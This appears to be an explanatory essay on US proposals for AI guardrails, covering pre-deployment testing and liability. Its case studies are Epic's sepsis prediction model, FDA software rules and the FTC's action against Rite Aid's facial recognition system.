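# Commonsense guardrails for AI: the case for testing before release and for accountability afterwards

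## What the call for guardrails asks for, and why

Employers, landlords, hospitals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants and tenants, warn staff about patients at risk and decide benefit claims. A person can lose a job, a home or medical care because such a system makes a mistake. In the United States, legislators, state attorneys general and advocacy groups want these systems tested before release and someone held accountable for any harm they cause afterwards. They often call these measures "commonsense guardrails". A guardrail in this sense is a legal or institutional requirement, which may apply to the organisation that builds a system (the developer) or the one that uses it on people (the deployer).

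Much of the demand for guardrails concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's work, housing, credit, health care, education, benefits or liberty. A growing part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which critics fear could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. Politicians use the same terms for both concerns.

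### Who uses the phrase

In June 2025, House Democrats wrote to Senate leaders against a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that "common sense" guardrails build consumers' trust and so help the industry. They wrote again in November, when the idea came back in talks on the annual defense bill. Their examples of good state law included quite different measures, such as Utah's disclosure rules for generative AI tools and California's safety and transparency requirements for the largest AI companies.

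The advocacy group Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations against the defense-bill proposal. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* used the phrase "commonsense AI safeguards", and the signatories listed harms including algorithmic decisions on rents, civil rights violations and help with making biological weapons. The consumer organisation Public Citizen came closest to demanding testing. Its *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* asked for guardrails to stop companies from deploying systems that are "untested, unsafe, and ripe for abuse".

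Civil rights groups, which prefer the word "safeguards", have made the most detailed request about everyday decisions. In July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, and its co-signers wrote to the House Democrats' commission on AI to ask for mandatory bias testing and independent audits in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. They also asked for a right for individuals to sue and a statute to secure disparate impact liability, the rule that a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate.

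Other calls for guardrails concern chatbots. The American Medical Association urged Congress to make chatbots disclose that they are not human and to bar them from posing as licensed clinicians. In April 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led a bill that would require AI companies to build "family accounts" through which parents could control their children's use of chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described the bill as an attempt to put safety guardrails on the technology.

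By September 2026, the phrase "commonsense guardrails" was also being applied to catastrophic risks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported for the news outlet Semafor that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the main impetus was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had warned of human extinction. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat and one of the negotiators, told Semafor that the bill would offer "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported for Reuters that the negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to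 show that they had taken reasonable precautions against harm.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz, who was working with Klobuchar on the bill, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted the federal government's proposed role in testing.

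These demands require different kinds of testing. An auditor who tests a hiring tool for bias can count how many men and women it recommends and compare the rates. An evaluator who tests whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon has to estimate the chance of an event that has not happened, and cannot run the full experiment. The duty also usually falls on different parties, since an employer can check its own hiring results but cannot examine a frontier model's training. Success with one kind of guardrail is therefore only weak evidence that the other will work.

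Support for guardrails in general is very broad. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But people tend to agree when a question names neither a particular rule nor its cost, and the senators who failed to settle on a text in September had public backing. The Leadership Conference, with the firm Voss Research and Strategy, asked more narrowly whether companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing should have to prove that their systems do not discriminate. About 75% said yes. The coalition campaigns for that rule, so its figure deserves some caution, but the question concerned a specific duty.

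### Five instruments

Most proposals draw on five instruments, alone or in combination.

- Pre-deployment testing is the measurement of a system's errors and hazards before anyone uses it on the public, ideally in the setting where it will work. It can catch faults that show up in numbers, such as frequent false alarms or lower accuracy for one group of people.
- An impact assessment is a written account, made before use, of a system's purpose, the people it affects, the likely harms and the safeguards. It can catch a bad plan, for example an accurate tool that leaves people with no way to appeal.
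- Disclosure means telling people that an AI system is judging them or talking to them, or publishing how a developer tests its models. It brings hidden uses to light and gives a rejected applicant a reason to ask questions.
- Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority when a deployed system causes, or nearly causes, specified harm. It can catch failures that arise only in use, including patterns too thin for any single deployer to notice.
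- Liability is a legal duty to compensate people harmed by a product or by conduct. Under negligence the injured person must show a failure to take reasonable care; under strict liability that is unnecessary. Liability can reach harms that nobody foresaw, provided that the victim finds out what happened and can prove it.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built the system. It can serve several of these purposes. An outside auditor may run the tests or check whether a company's impact assessment matches its practice.

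Engineers also use the word "guardrail" to mean software that blocks certain requests or outputs, or a limit on what an AI agent may do during a task. For example, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests and compares AI models, gives an agent no credit on an office-automation task if the agent commits a "guardrail violation", under the scoring rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A developer can install, loosen or remove such a filter at will, but it must comply with a legal guardrail even if it no longer wants to. A company may install a filter to satisfy a legal duty, but the filter itself gives an injured person no claim against anyone.

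### The argument for testing first

Supporters rarely set their argument out in steps. It has three main premises, and each does a different job.

The people affected by an AI system did not choose it and cannot inspect it. A tenant cannot switch the landlord's screening software the way a customer can switch word processors, and often does not know it exists. The Leadership Conference cites systems that recommended excluding qualified Black and Latino renters, and others that wrongly ended public benefits for people with disabilities. In both cases the person harmed was not the paying customer, so competition did little to punish the error. The argument is weaker for chatbots, which people generally choose for themselves, although they cannot inspect those either. It is stronger for catastrophic risk, because the victims might never have used the product.

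A second premise is that the firm does not bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose that a round of testing costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would save only $500,000 by spending $1 million, so it will skip the test even though society would gain from it. The same happens whenever the test costs less than the harm it would prevent but more than the firm's share of that harm. Legislators can close the gap by ordering the test or by using liability to make the firm pay for more of the harm. The Leadership Conference similarly argues that if victims had to show that a company meant to discriminate, developers and deployers would have a reason to stay ignorant of their systems' faults.

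The third premise is an analogy with other hazardous products, which makers must test before release. New drugs are the usual precedent, but American law treats hazardous products in several ways. Drug makers need approval before sale, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and most household goods reach the shops with no official review. The Leadership Conference compares AI with "other unsafe products" to argue that manufacturers cannot escape liability by pleading good intentions, which is an argument about what happens after sale. Alan Davidson, then head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, chose a different model in 2024. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reports his proposal for independent audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly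 affect physical safety or health, modelled on the financial audits of public companies. The analogy therefore supports some duty of care for dangerous products, but which duty depends on the product that AI most resembles, and a hiring tool and a frontier model may well resemble different ones.

### What "error-prone" means for current models

All three premises depend on AI systems making errors often enough to matter. One useful measure for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. Models answer 3,000 open-ended questions in fields that include business, health, law and software engineering, without tools such as web search.

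Measured hallucination rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting.

It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that Astra gets 59% of its answers wrong. It does not mean that. The firm counts a model's wrong answers and divides them by all the responses that were not correct:

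hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly would answer about 18 of the other 30 wrongly at a rate of 59%, and about one at a rate of 4%.

Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra on accuracy, and the three best results, all from Fable, range from 77% to 79%. Astra therefore misses at least 23 questions in 100 and gives a wrong answer to at least 13 of them.

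A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the leading models, has a rate of 8%. Fable has the best net score, which rewards correct answers and deducts wrong ones. Its 79% accuracy and net score of 67 imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 questions in 100, more than half of those it did not answer correctly. For a nurse or a benefits caseworker, a model that says when it does not know may be more useful than one that is a few points more accurate, because a missing answer prompts someone to look the matter up and a plausible error does not.

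Developers have some control over this. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing partly on tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones. Models score higher on such tests by attempting every question, which gives companies a reason to train them to do so. The rate can also fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% to 51% with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra, though these figures come from an older version of the test and are not directly comparable with the 59%.

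An employer or a hospital cannot tell from these numbers how often its own system will fail. A chatbot that can search a hospital's records will make different mistakes from one that answers from memory, and a tool that ranks job applicants may never answer a factual question. Someone has to measure the errors in the setting where the system will be used, which is a fair part of the case for pre-deployment testing.

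### The case against new rules

Opponents can accept much of this and still reject new requirements, first because they think existing law suffices. An employer who uses software to reject applicants is subject to the same discrimination statutes as one who rejects them by hand. Consumer protection law already forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and courts hear negligence claims about new technology without a special statute. On this view, an AI law mostly adds paperwork to duties firms already have, and the threat of a lawsuit will make a sensible firm test anyway.

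That last step holds only if victims discover what happened to them and can prove it, which is hard if the systems are hidden, as the argument assumes. Whether existing law is enough also depends partly on which parts of it survive. The Leadership Conference warns that the current administration is trying to eliminate disparate impact liability, and that people would then have to prove intentional discrimination, "something nearly impossible to prove".

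Rules also delay useful products, and those delays harm people too. If a hospital waits a year for an assessor to approve a tool that finds disease earlier, some patients will go undiagnosed in the meantime, and nobody will trace their deaths to the rule. The cost of audits is hardest on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread it over. In testimony to a House committee, Public Citizen (2025) denied that regulation conflicts with competitiveness, citing railroads, pharmaceuticals and social media as industries where a lack of early guardrails had not sped up progress. These examples are suggestive at best, because nobody can observe the same industries under stricter rules. The AI industry is not united against regulation, since LaCasse reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in September 2026 for mandatory national safety requirements. But a large company can bear such requirements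 more easily than its smaller rivals, so OpenAI's support does not show that the requirements are cheap.

The objection that early rules fit badly seems hardest to answer for frontier models. In a June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's capability in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The framework based duties on "severe risk" without defining the term. It left the missing methods to be developed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, together with the companies under evaluation. The objection is much weaker for bias testing, where the basic comparison of rates between groups is simple and familiar.

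Even a good test goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and by October 2026 it had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed. If a legislature had written a pass mark on the original test into law, it would have needed to amend the law within a year. It could instead require testing and let an agency choose the test, but then the requirement would have no practical effect until the agency chose one.

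## A hospital sepsis alert, and the precedent of medical approval

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths. Doctors often struggle to recognise it in time, so hospitals have been keen to use software that warns them. One of the most common products is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had adequately checked how well it worked.

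### How the alert spread

Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and released it in 2018. It is a statistical formula that weighs items in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes. Each hospital picks the score at which the software alerts staff. MedCity News (2021) explained that a lower setting produces more alerts, while a higher one may miss some patients.

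About 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records software, so they could easily turn on the alert in a system their staff had open all day. They also had an incentive to use it, because federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Epic reported in its information sheet that the model was 76% to 83% accurate. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, became curious about such products after the university's health system asked him to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. The health system had a licence for the sepsis model, but nobody had independently validated it.

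Patients had no say in this, but the buyers were large organisations with the doctors and records to test the model themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally. That counts against the idea that well-informed customers will discipline a developer without any rule.

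### What the Michigan test found

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it contained a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

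The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The team measured 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. A legal duty to test would therefore have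 achieved little here if the developer could choose what counted as a case.

A nurse cannot tell from the AUC what an alert means. To find out, the researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, and counted the results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

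Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches:

843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

The model missed the other two-thirds. A false positive is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition, and there were 6,128 of them. The share of alerts that were right was

843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The model wrongly flagged only 17% of the patients without sepsis (6,128 ÷ 35,903), but those patients outnumbered the patients with sepsis by 14 to one, so most of its alerts were false. Even if the model had caught 80% of sepsis cases with the same false-positive rate, only a quarter of its alerts would have been right. Any warning system for an uncommon event has this problem. Staff who find no sepsis after seven out of eight alerts may start to ignore them, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

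Many of the 843 patients did not need the software, because their doctors were already treating them. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital got one potentially useful warning for every 38 alerts. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway and roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of all the patients whose treatment was late.

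### Epic's reply, and the second version

Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Healthcare IT News, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals do before going live. It said their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wanted to flag many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also argued that, in real use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

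The point about thresholds is fair with regard to the number of alerts. With a higher threshold, the system would have raised fewer false alarms, though it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. But the choice of threshold does not explain the AUC of 0.63, which summarises performance across every possible threshold.

Epic had better evidence from other hospitals. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, though the association may have other causes. Later in 2021 it pointed to an independent randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* covered the trial, in which patients whose carers saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner. A mediocre predictor can still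 help if it prompts busy staff to look again, and the Michigan team could not tell from retrospective records whether that happened.

A later, more damaging evaluation of the same model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations to test when the model's predictions were accurate. The AUC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was included, but fell to 0.62 when only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When the researchers then removed all scores from after the first sign that doctors were acting on a suspicion of sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model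 was picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the record, which would mean that its alerts mostly told doctors what they already thought.

By then Epic had replaced the model. It released a second version in August 2022 with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the revision. Hospitals can adjust the new version using data from their own past patients.

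Wong and colleagues tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But most of its alerts were still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

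Performance also varied widely between hospitals. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a flood of alerts or hardly any. The authors recommend that each hospital test the model locally. Despite four years of unfavourable published results, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 used the new one.

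### Why no regulator had checked it

A company generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. It must not analyse medical images or signals.

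A developer could argue that a sepsis score meets the conditions, because it draws on the patient's record and leaves the decision to the doctor. The argument is weakest on the last condition, since a nurse can hardly review a proprietary formula during a shift. The FDA published its final interpretation only in September 2022, four years after Epic's release. According to MedTech Dive, the agency then made clear that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device. By that time, hospitals were already using such tools without FDA review. The agency authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024. Until then, there was no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using an uncleared one.

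The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The main relaxation covers software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if it meets the other conditions.

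The FDA still regulates sepsis alerts as medical devices. The devices listed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for a public session in March, include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. Faruq and Deoras explain that people under time pressure tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. For the same reason, the FDA will generally leave alone a calculator that estimates a patient's future heart risk from routine data, but not one that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours.

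The practical effect of this is less certain. The FDA describes the guidance as non-binding (FDA, 2026). The agency cleared a sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. Suchi Saria, who led the research behind the product, said that no other cleared test or device monitors patients before a clinician suspects sepsis, according to epocrates, which drew on a Johns Hopkins University release. Saria has an interest in saying so, but if it is true, Epic's model, which scores every inpatient, monitors patients this way in hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

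A separate federal office certifies electronic health records, and it has loosened its rules on AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts that, from January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, its training data and how its developer had validated it. People in the industry called this list a "model card". Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the office issued a final rule in October 2026 that eliminates the cards. Most of the rule takes effect in late December. When the office proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes.

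That reason has some merit. A card for the original Epic model could have truthfully reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a busy doctor would have learned little from it. But a hospital analyst might have noticed from the card that the developer had defined sepsis by billing codes. Without the cards, that analyst has to rely on what the vendor chooses to share.

### Two introductions with testing built in

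Swedish researchers took a different approach to introducing AI into breast cancer screening. They ran a trial with about 106,000 women, randomly assigning each woman's scans to be read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with help from AI. In January, *The Lancet* published the full results as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January report on the trial.

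This design compares staff who have the tool with staff who do not, so it answers the question that the Michigan records left open. The trial also followed the women after screening. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI prevents them. Recruitment began in 2021, nearly five years before the full results.

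Utah chose a faster method for a less dangerous task. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

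If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate would make no serious errors in 100 cases about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without a serious error, the same reasoning lowers the upper limit to about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams. For a drug that can kill, six serious errors in every thousand prescriptions would be far too many, and Utah would need more cases before it loosened the oversight. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the AI prescribes better or worse than a doctor would.

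### Drug approval as the model

Drug approval, the usual precedent for testing before release, owes its modern form largely to thalidomide. From the late 1950s companies sold this sedative in dozens of countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the application without better evidence of safety.

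Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. The new law required the FDA to approve a drug before sale and made companies prove with well-controlled studies that it worked. This history fits the argument imperfectly, because Kelsey had already stopped thalidomide on safety grounds under the old law, and the main new requirement concerned effectiveness.

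The question about the sepsis model, though, was whether it worked. Under a rule like that of 1962, Epic would have had to show that its alert helped patients before selling it, and Michigan would not have had to rely on a committee chairman's curiosity. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) argued for a federal agency with the power to keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until it had reviewed them. The AI researcher Gary Marcus urged a similar safety review for widely deployed AI in testimony to the Senate in 2023. A duty to test can also arise without an approval agency. The Federal Trade Commission found one in existing consumer law when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

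Software differs from drugs in ways that weaken the analogy. A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, but the same sepsis score meant different things in Atlanta and Ann Arbor. Developers also update software often, so national approval of one version would be little evidence about next year's. Even the FDA does not treat most devices like drugs. It clears many because they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, often without a trial like the one in Sweden.

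### The cost of delay

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law in 1973. He used data from the years before the law to forecast how many new drugs companies would introduce given the size of the market, then compared the forecast with what happened. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the drop to the law. He found little sign that the drugs kept off the market were worse than the ones that reached it. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

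His reasoning also explains why a regulator might be too cautious. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but hardly anyone traces a death to a delay in approving a drug. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for too much evidence.

Critics have replied that the law was not the only thing that changed. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, although the American decline was steeper. Regulation therefore explains only part of the American decline. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. The FDA later reviewed roughly 3,400 products that had entered the market before 1962 and judged about a thousand of them ineffective, which suggests that doctors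 and patients had not been very good at rejecting useless drugs on their own. Peltzman's comparison may have missed this, because he inferred a drug's value partly from what people were willing to pay for it.

How much people lose by waiting for an AI product to be tested depends on whether it works, which nobody knows before the test. The mammography system did work, and health services that waited until January 2026 probably found some cancers later than they could have. Waiting for a test of the first Epic model would have done much less harm. The MetroHealth trial suggests that some patients would have lost a benefit, but at Michigan the model was no better than chance once doctors' own suspicions were excluded.

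The delay can also be short. The Michigan team needed less than a year of hospital records, and a hospital can test a new model by recording its scores without showing them to staff, while patients receive their usual care. Proposals to hold back frontier models for a government review face the same objection, but this reply is weaker there because no comparable setting exists in which to count how often a catastrophe would have followed.

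## Rite Aid's facial recognition, and the duty to test under existing law

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of acting illegally, partly because it had not tested the facial recognition software it used to spot suspected shoplifters. No statute explicitly required Rite Aid to test the software. Opponents of new AI rules can cite the case as evidence that existing law works.

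### How the system worked in the stores

Rite Aid used facial recognition from about 2012 to 2020, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. The FTC's complaint (2023) described a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, many of whom the company believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. Many of their pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

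Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and the software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for each comparison. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had set with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally omitted the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

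In one five-day period, the software produced more than 900 alerts for a single person on the list, in over 130 stores across the country. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx added another picture, which set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". According to the FTC, this picture accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies a total of more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks.

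Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Black, Asian and Latino customers would therefore have faced more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

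Rite Aid's facial recognition system was probably not equally accurate across racial groups. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. This evidence is indirect, because Rite Aid kept too few records for anyone to calculate a false-match rate for each group. Staff failed to record an outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

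Rite Aid had several chances to find out how accurate the software was. It did not ask its first vendor for test results, although the vendor disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification in its contract. It ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again did not look for evidence of accuracy.

Rite Aid told Supermarket News that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC, however, counted hundreds of stores and at least seven years of use. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

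### From a missing test to an unfair practice

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and does not mention software. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC listed the injuries as humiliation, searches, lost access to medicines and the risk of wrongful arrest. Rite Aid hid the system from customers, so they could hardly avoid it.

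The FTC argued that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, not that every false alert was illegal. Those steps included testing the system, setting standards for the pictures it used, training staff and monitoring. The reasoning resembles negligence, but the FTC can act without waiting for an injured customer to discover the system and sue. That partly answers the worry that existing law fails when victims do not know what happened to them.

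The FTC's argument is weakest on the benefits of Rite Aid's system. The agency dismissed them in one sentence without estimating how much theft the alerts had prevented, and a judge might have wanted that estimate. But Rite Aid would have struggled to show a benefit, since it did not know how often its alerts were right.

The settlement, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. To use facial recognition after the ban, or another biometric surveillance system at any time, it would have to test the system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards.

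The order requires these tests to "materially replicate" the conditions of actual use, including the cameras and employees' role. The company must check the system's results against independent evidence, such as identity documents, and measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability. At least once a month it must review the watchlist and remove pictures that have led to two or more wrong results, which would have removed the one from the Bronx. It may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, and it must shut one down if it cannot promptly eliminate a substantial risk to consumers.

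The order sets no maximum error rate, so it will not go out of date as software improves, but a company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about what "likely to be accurate" means. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya calling the order a "baseline" for the industry, but it legally binds only Rite Aid. The company closed its last stores in October 2025 with the ban still in force, so the order's conditions for testing facial recognition never came into use.

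### What the government's own tests measure

Rite Aid could have started with public data from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Developers voluntarily submit face recognition algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of government photographs. In a one-to-one test, the algorithm checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In a one-to-many test, it searches a database for a face, as Rite Aid's software did. The operator sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. As with the sepsis alert, setting it involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

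NIST's main study of demographic differences in face recognition is Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

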